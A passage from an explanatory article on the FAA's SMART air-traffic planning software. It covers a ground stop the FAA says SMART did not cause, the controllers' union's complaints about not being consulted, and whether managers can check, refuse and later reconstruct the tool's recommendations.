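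The letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The FAA blamed a telecommunications failure and ruled out SMART as the cause, saying it doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. If it has no direct feed, a fault in SMART is unlikely to corrupt a controller's screen, but it could still lead to a bad traffic plan.

The controllers' union supported the idea before the launch. Its president, Nick Daniels, described SMART as a way to plan the day's traffic and said that humans would continue to separate aircraft. According to BigGo Finance, the union later said that the FAA hadn't consulted it on the tool's design, testing or introduction. Controllers can want better planning and still object to hearing about a tool only after others have decided how it will work.

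### Can anyone check, refuse and reconstruct it?

SMART should give local managers, who receive a plan before flights depart, much longer to consider it than a controller has to consider advice about a conflict. To use that time well, the managers need training and some independent evidence, such as their own knowledge of staffing and weather. The lawmakers' reports of short notice suggest that some staff started without the training.

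Local managers are formally allowed to refuse a recommendation, but it is less certain that they can do so without penalty. The alleged retaliation was against people who questioned the rollout, not people who rejected a reroute. But managers who believed the reports might hesitate to turn down advice from headquarters. Days before the launch, airlines still couldn't find out whether they could opt out, according to Politico's reporting in Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed* (2026). The FAA could publish how often facilities reject recommendations, without naming the managers. A rate close to zero would be a reason to investigate.

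Least is known about SMART's records. The FAA's fact sheet doesn't say what the software logs, but it does say that the software continuously updates its forecasts and recommendations. By the time a sector is overloaded, the forecast may therefore look quite different from the one the manager saw. For each recommendation, the FAA should save the forecast behind it, any changes the specialists made, and the manager's reason for accepting or refusing it. Otherwise investigators might judge the manager against information that arrived after the decision.
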